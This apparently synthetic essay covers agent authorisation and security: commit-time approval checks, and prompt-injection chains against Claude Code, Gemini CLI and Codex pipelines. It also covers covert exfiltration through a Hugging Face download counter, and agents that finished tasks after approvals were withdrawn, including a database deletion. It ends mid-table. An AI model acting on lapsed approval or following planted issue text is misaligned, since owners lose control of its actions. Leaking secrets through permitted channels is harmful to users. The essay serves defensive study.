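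Santos-Grueiro's implementation, COMMITGATE, is a monitor in front of the sink. The agent passes only the identifiers of its justifications, so it cannot write its own evidence. A trusted adapter collects signed statements from the service responsible for each fact, such as the approval service for the grant and the ticket service for the ticket's version. COMMITGATE verifies the signatures, looks up the current state, compares the request with the approved effect, and selects the first complete justification.

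That result is provisional because an approval can lapse a millisecond later. The sink therefore checks the authority again in the same indivisible operation as the write, such as a database transaction, so that nothing can change between the two.

This is harder when one service stores the approval and another stores the ticket, since the ticket service cannot freeze the approval service's records. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permit that covers the exact effect and expires after a set time. The ticket service uses up the reservation as part of the write. The drawback is that a withdrawn approval can still take effect until the reservation expires. CONTINUITY, another 2026 proposal that Santos-Grueiro compares with this one, rejects the withdrawn approval, but it accepts an approval given for version 7 of a ticket that has since moved to version 8.

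COMMITGATE adds less than a millisecond on average to an operation that takes 47 to 57 milliseconds. Contention is a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 requests with approvals for the same version of a ticket arrive together, the first one changes the version and the service rejects the other 15.

### Agents that act on lapsed approvals

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that they have lost their approval and stop. The test used five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorised effect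 when nothing enforced the rule.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused many of its runs under a cybersecurity filter. The design partly explains the results in the first column, since an agent without a signal often could not discover the change. But the agents' ordinary reading tools could reveal 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9. The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice. Most did not use the status tool well. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so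 in only 12.

Even a cautious model cannot respond to a change in the ticket or its approval that comes after the model's last turn. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, pauses for approval and then runs the approved call without rechecking the ticket. In 23 runs where the ticket or its approval changed during the pause, LangChain carried out 28 writes that were no longer authorized. With COMMITGATE's adapter in place, it carried out none of them in the matching runs.

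An agent can also invalidate its own approval. When given two approved changes to the same ticket, all five models sent both in one message. The first change moved the ticket to a new version, which the second change's approval did not cover, but LangChain applied the second change anyway. Both approvals were valid when the agent requested the changes, and no outsider interfered.

Success on the task hides such failures. In three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent changed the account. Four of the models still made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's scorer, which checks only the final database, gave every run full marks.

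Agents could often continue after a refusal. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix to the live system after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 attempts succeeded without a check on the approval, and none succeeded with one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published to a separately approved test system instead. The instructions had named that alternative, so the result does not show that agents would find one themselves.

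COMMITGATE allowed no unauthorised effects, as expected, because the sink and the scoring applied the same rule. The tests show that existing frameworks and services can enforce such a rule with little overhead and still let approved work through. They don't assess whether an organisation has chosen the right rule.

### What the proofs cover and what the sink has to do

Santos-Grueiro also proved the design's main properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The central theorem is that if every protected write goes through the sink and each commit is a single indivisible step, every effect has a complete, valid justification when the sink applies it, however approvals and versions change between steps. Another is that a reservation works only once and only for the effect it names. The proofs also rule out pooled evidence, assuming that the services issue their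 statements honestly and never reuse an identifier.

The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python program that implements it, and they leave out crashes and policy changes. Lean also checks 20 counterexamples that show the limits of the guarantees. An unauthorised effect can occur if a write bypasses the sink or if the sink relies on an earlier check. It can also occur if the policy omits a relevant fact, even when the sink works perfectly.

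Of the 17 advisories, 14 concern facts that every commit-time policy has to check. The other three depend on facts that somebody has to think to list: the contents of a script, the program a command name refers to, and the folder a link leads to. Environment variables like those in the Cursor case raise the same difficulty, because a check can account for them only if the policy treats them as part of the effect.

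The rule also requires a sink that can check and write in one step. A ticket system, a database and a Git repository can all do this, and Santos-Grueiro built working versions for each. An ordinary shell command cannot, because it may change several files and contact several hosts one after another, and each change persists as soon as it is made. Staging, which means holding those changes back until they are checked, would provide the missing step. If another company runs the service, that company would have to add the check or agree to honour reservations.

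Disclosure needs an earlier check than most other effects. Once the agent's software sends a web request that carries a secret, the secret has been revealed, even if the receiving service rejects the request. The sink would therefore have to be the component that sends the request.

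## How outsiders reach a pipeline's credentials through an agent

Checking that an agent is authorised to act doesn't establish whose instructions it is following. An agent in a build pipeline may hold credentials that let it change a team's code. It may also read issues, the bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can post on a public repository. If an issue contains a prompt injection, the agent can use its credentials for someone who has no rights in the repository.

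Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks the program's authority leads it to use that authority for them.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), after an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, which it saved in a directory Tymshare had given it permission to write to. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

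The operating system did check the compiler's permissions, but this didn't help because the compiler had the permission it needed. In the version told in a UT Austin lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, updating the billing file is part of the compiler's job, so Tymshare could not simply have withdrawn the permission.

Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file name. It could refuse every file in its own directory, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Lists of protected paths for coding agents also have to be updated for each new sensitive file.

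Hardy concluded that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it meant to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two. With it, the compiler could have tried to open the debugging file under the user's authority, and the operating system would have refused. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

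Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify an object and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics file. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such capability to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name doesn't grant one.

### Agents as deputies

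A pipeline agent acts with permissions from the repository's owner, often on text written by outsiders. When the agent changes something, GitHub checks the agent's token, which is valid even if an outsider's text prompted the change. The security company Aikido considers a workflow at risk if it inserts outsiders' text directly into the prompt of an agent such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Codex.

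Agents are easier to mislead than Hardy's compiler. The compiler followed its code exactly, and the user controlled only a file name, whereas text in an issue can influence which action an agent takes. An agent may also be able to read its own credentials and disclose them, and the outsider can then use them without the agent. Since nobody is waiting to answer approval requests in a pipeline, the team or the vendor has to approve the agent's tools in advance.

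### How the right to edit issues led to control of the code

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude Code inside a repository's workflows, for example to review code or sort new issues. By default, it accepts requests only from users with write access. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes two ways outsiders could get past that restriction. The security company GMO Flatt Security, where RyotaK works, published the findings in June.

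Anthropic's GitHub action, which runs an agent in a project's pipeline, checked who was making each request but accepted any GitHub App. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues on a public repository without being installed there. An outsider's issue could therefore reach an agent able to obtain a token for changing code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anthropic ran the action in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and four days later Anthropic changed the default so that apps could not start the action.

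The other involved two workflows that many repositories ran side by side.

| | Issue-sorting workflow | Assistant workflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could start it | Anyone | Users with write access |
| Rights listed in the workflow file | Read code, edit issues | Read code, issues and pull requests; prove its identity to other services |
| Most powerful token within reach | One that can edit any issue in the repository | One that can change code and workflow files |

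An outsider could get the sorting agent to reveal its token and then use the token to edit an issue in which a trusted user had called the assistant. The assistant would treat the altered text as the trusted user's request, so the outsider could use the assistant to gain write access to the code.

Anthropic's documentation had warned that opening a workflow to everyone was risky, but described issue labelling as an acceptable use. The seemingly minor right to edit issues became powerful because the assistant checked who had created an issue, not who had last changed it. The assistant's own rights were also hard to see. Its workflow file granted only read access to the code, but the workflow could send Anthropic its proof of identity and receive a token with write access.

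Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. Anthropic also stopped publishing a summary of each run by default and removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts. It made these fixes in several rounds between February and April, as RyotaK kept finding ways around them.

On 17 February, before the repairs were complete, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which makes a coding agent. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, they stole the token that Cline used to publish its package on npm and released a version containing an unauthorised agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

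### Secrets removed from one tool but not another

To keep outsiders from extracting secrets through the agent's shell, Anthropic had Claude Code run shell commands in a sandbox without the secrets in workflows that outsiders could start. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that the file-reading tool lacked this protection because it ran inside Claude Code's main process, which still held the secrets. Permission to read files therefore also gave the agent access to the workflow's Anthropic API key and possibly to other credentials. The agent could then send these out through any outgoing channel the workflow allowed, such as a comment on an issue.

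Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April, and Anthropic released a fix six days later in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open several system files that expose this information. As trackr.live points out, this fix is separate from the fixes that followed RyotaK's report, and a team needs both.

Microsoft demonstrated this flaw in its own lab, but it began the research after seeing real prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one repository, an agent that could search and read the code and open pull requests acted on any new issue. An issue written as a feature request led the agent to propose a change that would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to a documentation site. The change would have taken effect only if a person or an automatic merge accepted it. The repository was a copy of a larger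 project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a user's configuration. In each case, one component treated something as safe, and a later component with more authority relied on that judgement.

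| Agent | What the vendor relied on | What an outsider could reach | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Checks on the text of commands approved in advance | The workflow's secrets | Three patches over about three months |
| Gemini CLI | Removing secrets from the agent's process | The pipeline's secrets and write access to the code | A new trust model for unattended use |
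| Codex | Withholding the GitHub token from the run that read the issue | The instructions of a later run that had the token | Separate jobs for the two runs |

According to an attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, the Claude Code action approved some version-control commands in advance, and its checks missed that one of them could start another program. Anthropic removed most shell access. Meged then found that Claude Code confined some file-reading commands to the project folder but automatically approved others without that limit. Anthropic first replied that the limit was never meant as a security barrier, much as it had answered Wiz about symbolic links. After Meged demonstrated a route for getting the secrets out, Anthropic closed it. The last of the three flaws, CVE-2026-54316, let data leave through permitted websites.

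Google's action ran on every new issue in the Gemini CLI repository and approved all of the agent's tool calls. Google had removed the secrets from the agent's process, but the agent could still read them from the process that started it. Anthropic's file-reading tool had the same problem, because Anthropic had blocked one route to the secrets but left them within reach. Google also kept a list of permitted commands, but checked it only when the tools were set up, not when they ran. According to Underhill (2026, *Black Hat 2026*), Google gave the flaw the maximum severity of 10 and accepted that its fix would break existing setups.

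The attacks that Witts and Underhill describe were all demonstrations by Novee. Witts adds that the vendors had patched all the flaws by the time of the talk.

### Instructions left for the next Codex run

It is more debatable where the fault lay in the Codex case. OpenAI used a workflow with two Codex runs to label issues in its own repository. The first run read and classified each issue. An ordinary program checked the classification, and the second run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label.

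Both runs worked in the same copy of the repository. Codex loads instructions for each run from `AGENTS.md`, which the first run could write to. An outsider's issue could therefore get the first run to leave instructions there that the second would load as the project's own. The program between the two runs found nothing wrong because the classification was fine. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, OpenAI had given the first run no tools, but the attack required that run to write a file, so it must still have been able to.

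OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. According to the attendee's notes, OpenAI also added `AGENTS.md` to a set of protected files, but Underhill reports that OpenAI documented it as untrusted input. Documentation alone would leave each team to protect itself, and Underhill relays Novee's warning that organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

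Changing the workflow makes sense if the sandbox worked as intended. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's own description from November, describes the sandbox as enforcing user-controlled limits on file and network access. By that standard it did not fail, since the workflow allowed writing in the workspace and the first run wrote there. Novee objects to the software around the sandbox, which treated one file in the workspace as instructions for later runs.

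Novee has the better case about the product as a whole. OpenAI already makes the `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only inside the sandbox, and a file of instructions for the next run is similarly dangerous. Protecting it everywhere would have a drawback, because developers also ask agents to keep these instructions up to date.

### Separating reading from acting

To prevent such attacks, Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A team can follow the rule by splitting the work between a job that reads the issue and picks from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "duplicate", and an ordinary program that checks the answer is on the list and applies the label. A prompt injection can then produce a wrong label, but it can't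 reach the code.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how a GitHub issue, which anyone could open, reached an agent in OpenAI's pipeline and might have led to control over releases of Codex. According to *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), Worty and Madder extracted tokens in their own test environment, under a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's public configuration, and did not prove that the whole chain worked. Antipov found no evidence of an infected release. After the report, OpenAI replaced the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands.

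Such a model can sort issues, but it can't reproduce a bug or test a repair, and those tasks are much of the reason for putting an agent in a pipeline. The division also fails if anything else passes between the jobs, as `AGENTS.md` did. Pipelines often keep a cache of files that one run saves to make later runs faster. In June 2026 GitHub restricted cache writes in runs triggered by untrusted events, because a more privileged run might later use those files. The affected runs can no longer save work for later ones.

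Even a small agent may break the Rule of Two. RyotaK points out that the Claude Code action needs an Anthropic API key, so an agent that reads and labels outsiders' issues already has all three of Microsoft's ingredients. To avoid this, the team would have to keep the key in a separate process that the agent can't inspect.

### Limiting who can start the agent

If only people with write access can start the agent, a stranger can't trigger it by opening an issue. This restriction is simple, but a maintainer then has to start the agent for each stranger's report, so the public projects that receive the most of these reports lose automatic sorting.

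It also controls who starts the agent but not whose text the agent reads. When a maintainer asks for help with an outsider's issue, the agent reads the outsider's words. Anthropic's action now ignores edits made after the request, so it also misses genuine corrections. Hostile text that was already in the issue still reaches the agent.

RyotaK, who has told Anthropic of about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against letting everyone start the action, even when its permissions look harmless. This is sound advice for any workflow with valuable credentials.

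### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Microsoft also advises teams to give each token the fewest rights its workflow needs, use a separate key for each workflow and environment, and watch for unusual use. If an outsider steals a key, the damage stays within one workflow, and the team can cancel that key without stopping the other workflows. However, the team has more keys to manage, and a job fails whenever someone has left out a right it needs.

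A permission can only be as narrow as the service allows. GitHub's permission to write issues covers every issue in a repository, including those opened by trusted users, which is how the sorting workflow came to affect the assistant.

Giving a credential a short lifetime helps most when a thief finds it after it has expired. It helps less during an attack on a running pipeline, because the outsider can use the credential at once or get the pipeline to request another. For instance, npm lets a pipeline prove its identity for each release, so the team doesn't have to store a permanent publishing token like the one stolen from Cline. Antipov notes that Codex's releases use this method, but that an attacker who controlled the right workflow might have been able to publish through it anyway.

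### Passing authority with the request

Capabilities would go further by tying the agent's authority to the request that started it. When someone opens an issue, the pipeline could give the sorting agent a capability to label that issue and nothing else. An outsider who obtained it could mislabel their own issue but could not edit a trusted user's. The single-use reservations in COMMITGATE are similar in that each covers an exact effect.

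GitHub's permissions don't divide that finely, so a team would have to build an intermediary that holds the broader token and carries out only the requests a capability covers. The team would also have to maintain the intermediary, and an attacker who stole its token would still get the broader access.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but found that capability systems were usually smaller because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. This finding calls for some caution because Hardy's employer sold such a system. Hardy also warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system could combine the disadvantages of both, and an intermediary in front of GitHub is such an addition.

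Capabilities also offer less protection against misuse when a language model holds them than when a compiler does. The compiler's code fixed which capability it would use for the statistics and which for the debugging output. An agent with one capability to read a confidential document and another to comment on a public issue decides how to use them by interpreting text, some of which an outsider may have written. That text could lead the agent to copy the document into a comment without exceeding the capabilities it holds. A team therefore has to give each run very few capabilities, or track which data came from outsiders and restrict what the agent may do after reading it.

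## How data leaves through permitted channels

An agent that may read a private file and send an email can disclose the file in two permitted steps. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and gives this pairing as a typical case of data theft. Each step looks legitimate, and only the movement of data between them reveals the leak. The second step can also be writing a log entry that an outsider reads later, or answering an outside request with internal data. Sometimes no single piece of data is sensitive, and the harm comes from collecting many pieces in one place.

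*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) recommends restricting either the sensitive files or the outgoing channels. For example, a team could block the file that holds its access keys, or allow email only to named correspondents. Blocking the file doesn't protect a key that someone has copied into an ordinary document. Restricting email is more reliable because it limits which people receive the data. A list of permitted websites limits only which servers receive it, and many people may be able to see what arrives there.

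Companies also use data leakage prevention software, which looks for sensitive content and suspicious connections. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on high-performance computers, argues that this software works when the leak is recognisable from the content or the connection. The software was not designed for a hijacked agent that sends data over a legitimate encrypted connection. Identifying that kind of leak requires judging, based on the agent's task, whether it should have read the data or contacted the server at all.

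### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule about such combinations comes from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant instructions in the content, and the agent may follow them by fetching the data and sending it out. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

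Willison's definition of external communication includes any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any link the agent shows to a user who might click it. A single tool can provide all three abilities. One GitHub connector could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private material.

Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of theft in products from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Users who combine tools from different makers don't get that protection, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

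Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Some models have since become much harder to mislead. Trajectory Labs measured an attack success rate of about one in 1,100 against the newest Claude models, but an outsider who can post thousands of issues or emails at almost no cost could still succeed at that rate.

### The Agents Rule of Two

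For pipelines, Microsoft recommends a broader rule from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] having access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing state or communicating externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

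Willison's rule concerns stolen data, while Meta's also covers damage. An agent that follows a planted instruction to delete a production database discloses no data, but it has used its access to a sensitive system and its ability to change that system.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect the user's private messages and forward them. The developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, which keeps out untrusted input but leaves the user to deal with strangers' messages. The developer could also run it without real private data, but then it could no longer manage the user's inbox. To restrict what it sends, the developer could allow replies only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

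Meta applies the rule to three other imagined agents:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public travel assistant | Untrusted web pages; the user's private data | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit web addresses it composed itself |
| Web research assistant | Untrusted web pages; requests to any address | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent has little private information |
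| Internal coding agent | Production systems; the power to change them | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks |

The coding agent's filter has to establish who wrote each piece of text. This can be difficult, as the edited issues in RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's GitHub action showed.

An agent may also change its permitted pair of capabilities during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This lets one agent do both jobs, but the permission system has to track what the agent has already read. Data labels, which mark where data came from and who may read it, can make that record more detailed.

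### What the two rules exclude and miss

Both rules exclude a lot of ordinary work. A coding agent that reads documentation on the web, works on private code and pushes its changes has all three properties. Under Meta's rule it needs supervision, which often means approval requests and approval fatigue. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings without reading them and that human supervision suits background tasks poorly. It is studying whether other AI systems could do the checking.

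The rules also don't prevent harm that involves no attacker. The Replit agent that erased a live database needed only access to the database and the ability to change it. Meta's rule allows that combination when an agent reads nothing untrusted. Meta acknowledges that the rule alone does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

A model with hidden malicious behaviour learned in training is another gap. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such a model can leak data only if five conditions hold together:

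*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*

The symbol ∧ means "and". *S* is access to a secret, *T* is the activation of the hidden behaviour, *A* is authority to propose or take an action, *E* is a permitted way out, and *R* is someone able to receive and interpret the result. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. The list omits untrusted content because the harmful instructions may already be in the model. Removing either the private data or the way out is therefore safer than removing the untrusted content, and it also prevents accidental disclosure.

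Information can also pass between sessions that each follow the rule. In OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow, the Codex run that read outsiders' text could pass instructions through a shared `AGENTS.md` file to the run that held the GitHub token. Long-term memory creates a similar risk because it can bring facts from many earlier conversations into one compromised session.

Before applying either rule, a team has to decide which tools communicate externally. An email tool obviously does. Willison also counts a tool described as reading web pages, though it may look harmless.

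### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied hidden communication long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants the result without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this leak the *confinement problem*. Unlike a bad result, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence that anything went wrong.

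Lampson described seven ways the data might leave and sorted the channels into three categories:

| Category | How information passes | One of Lampson's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage channel | The program writes something that another program can read | A temporary file that the owner can open |
| Legitimate channel | An output the program is supposed to produce carries extra information | The bill for the service |
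| Covert channel | Another program observes a side effect that nobody meant for communication | The program's effect on the computer's speed |

Security engineers now usually count storage channels as covert channels too. They call Lampson's third category *timing channels*, because the receiving program detects a change in how long something takes.

Agents can use any website that accepts contributions as a storage channel. Nolan reported in September 2026 that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board*).

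A program that never causes another program to run, even the operating system, can't leak data, but Lampson considered such total isolation impractical. A weaker rule allows a confined program to call others if each is trusted or also confined. A coding agent that pushes to GitHub can easily break this rule, because the push may start a pipeline that the agent's sandbox doesn't cover.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program sends through them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, so the program couldn't hide data in the amount. The operating system would have to enforce the customer's choices, perhaps by slowing the program down. Masking suits a program with predictable outputs better than an agent. People ask an agent to research a question partly because they don't know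 which pages it will need.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

### How much a channel can carry

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If an observer can distinguish *n* outcomes, a single observation carries at most

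log₂(*n*) bits.

The sender and the observer can agree in advance on what each outcome means, but *n* outcomes can represent at most *n* messages. An observation with 16 distinguishable outcomes therefore carries at most 4 bits, and the observer would need at least 32 such observations to learn a random 128-bit key.

Noise reduces the amount of information leaked because the observer sometimes mistakes one outcome for another. But Lampson points out that a sender can still get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the program has some effect on what the observer sees.

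The bound gives the amount of information but not its value, and a single bit could reveal whether a company has decided to buy a competitor. The bound also helps only if *n* is small and the number of observations is limited. An agent that composes its own web addresses can choose from so many that the bound offers little protection. Meta's restriction on the travel assistant limits it to addresses from trusted sources, but its choice among innocent pages can still carry information, and someone watching a single run may be unable to detect it.

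The US government adopted limits on channel capacity in the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating secure computers. The standard covered computers that held information at several levels of secrecy, where a program with access to secret data might signal to one without it. According to NCSC's *The Rainbow Books*, it first appeared in August 1983, and the Defense Department adopted a slightly revised version in December 1985.

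The standard's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets out three thresholds:

| Maximum rate | Guidance |
| --- | --- |
| More than 100 bits per second | Too high for a computer that anyone should call secure |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, where possible |

The first figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The guideline allows slow channels because many are part of a system's basic design, and narrowing them can also slow the system for legitimate users. Steven Lipner reached a similar conclusion in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he found that designers could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with few drawbacks, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

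These thresholds are too generous for today's agents. At 1 bit per second, a 128-bit key would leak in just over two minutes, and agents often work for hours. A team that guards short secrets would do better to limit the total number of bits an agent can send in a run than the rate at which it sends them. The guideline's advice about recording still applies, because a record lets an administrator investigate a channel that is impractical to close.

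### A public download count

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in Claude Code that could let data leave through a permitted read. The official record for CVE-2026-54316, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), describes a web-fetching tool that was pre-approved for all of Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models. Claude Code could request any page there without asking the user, even when the user had restricted which tools it could use.

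Hugging Face counts downloads of the files it hosts. An attacker could publish a repository there and use prompt injection to direct Claude Code to request files from it. The requests would change the download count, which would reveal information about what the agent had done. The attacker could thus obtain any files, environment variables or command output that Claude Code could access.

The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until it was fixed in 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) credits Novee with the report and notes that users with automatic updates had already received the fix when the advisory appeared. Copies inside other products can take longer to update. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists an affected version, 2.1.138, in OpenShift Dev Spaces. An assessment added to the official record on the day of publication lists no known exploitation.

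Published severity scores differ widely. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and accounts for how easy an attack is and what it can do. The highest score in the table comes from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats that score in *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) with the rating "critical".

| Scored by | CVSS version | Score | Does the attack depend on a user's action? | Can the attacker alter data? |
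| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official CVE record | 4.0 | 6.0, medium | Yes | No |
| GitLab | 3.1 | 6.5, medium | Yes | No |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | 5.3 | Yes | No |
| NVD | 3.1 | 9.1, critical | No | Yes |

The medium ratings fit the official description better because it mentions only data disclosure. The score of 10 that Witts reports from Meged's talk is for the Gemini CLI flaw, not this one.

The record classifies the flaw as a covert storage channel because the agent's requests change a stored number that someone else can read. Nobody had to break into Hugging Face, and its counter worked as intended. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of software working properly.

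OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same Claude Code tool, which checked web addresses too loosely and could send automatic requests to an attacker's site as though it were a trusted one. Stricter matching fixes that mislabeling, but it would not fix the Hugging Face case, where the action label was right because the request did go to the approved host. Approving only certain pages on a host can help, but someone still has to find out which pages leave a trace that outsiders can see.

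### Why a read can have effects

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and agents use to request pages, allows a read to change something. Each request has a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit data for processing. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), part of the current standard, classes GET as "safe" because the client, the program making the request, requests only a read and expects no change on the server.

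The server may still change something. Most servers log each request, and a request made by clicking an advertisement may charge the advertiser. Fielding also describes websites that put an instruction such as "delete" into a page's address, so that a GET request for that page deletes something. The standard requires site owners to disable such actions for safe methods, but the client can't verify that they have. The earlier HTTP/1.0 standard, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, also acknowledged that nobody could guarantee a GET request would have no side effects.

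HTTP's definition of a safe method works well for letting search engines follow links and browsers load pages in advance, and for making clear that a client isn't responsible for changes it didn't request. But a permission system is meant to protect the user, whose secrets can leak even when the agent asks only to read.

A GET request also discloses information before the server acts on it, because the server receives the address. Fielding warns that an address built from a user's input may contain sensitive data and notes that POST can carry such data outside the address. Using POST keeps the data out of places where addresses are visible, but a hostile server still receives it.

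OpenAI gave its cloud version of Codex internet access in June 2025 but left it off by default. It offered users who turned it on a list of permitted sites and recommended also limiting requests to GET and two other safe methods. Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025) called the advice on methods wise, but warned that any of the 71 sites on OpenAI's default list might provide a way to leak data. The flaw that Anthropic disclosed a year later was a way to leak data through a permitted site, though in another company's agent.

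Limiting methods is still worthwhile because it blocks ordinary uploads and, on well-behaved sites, prevents most deliberate changes. But it can't guarantee that nothing changes or that no information leaves. Witts reports that Meged advises security teams to find every action that an agent's software marks as "safe", "read-only" or "pre-approved", and then trace what later components do because of that mark. For web requests, the trace has to include the server and anyone who can see what the server publishes.

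## Working out an action's effects before it runs

Claude Code fetched Hugging Face pages without asking because its permission rules classed those reads as harmless. A permission system could avoid such mistakes if it could work out what each action would do before allowing it. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no method can do this for every system, even when the only effect to predict is a change in who may access what. Prediction works in some simpler systems. Elsewhere, developers rely on previews, declared effects and the judgement of language models.

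### Whether a right can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a sequence of permitted commands could ever give someone a right they should not have. They represented a system's permissions as an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object.

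A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the matrix. It can add or remove rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. Three commands adapted from the paper are enough to show how rights spread:

| Command | What the command requires | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create | Nothing | Adds a new file and gives its creator *own* |
| Confer read | The giver has *own* over the file | Gives another subject *read* over the file |
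| Indirect read | The reader has *indirect* over a subject that has *read* over the file | Gives the reader *read* while the command runs |

Suppose Sam creates a file called Data and confers *read* on Joe. A third user, Ann, already has *indirect* over Joe. The relevant part of the matrix then looks like this:

| | Joe | Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
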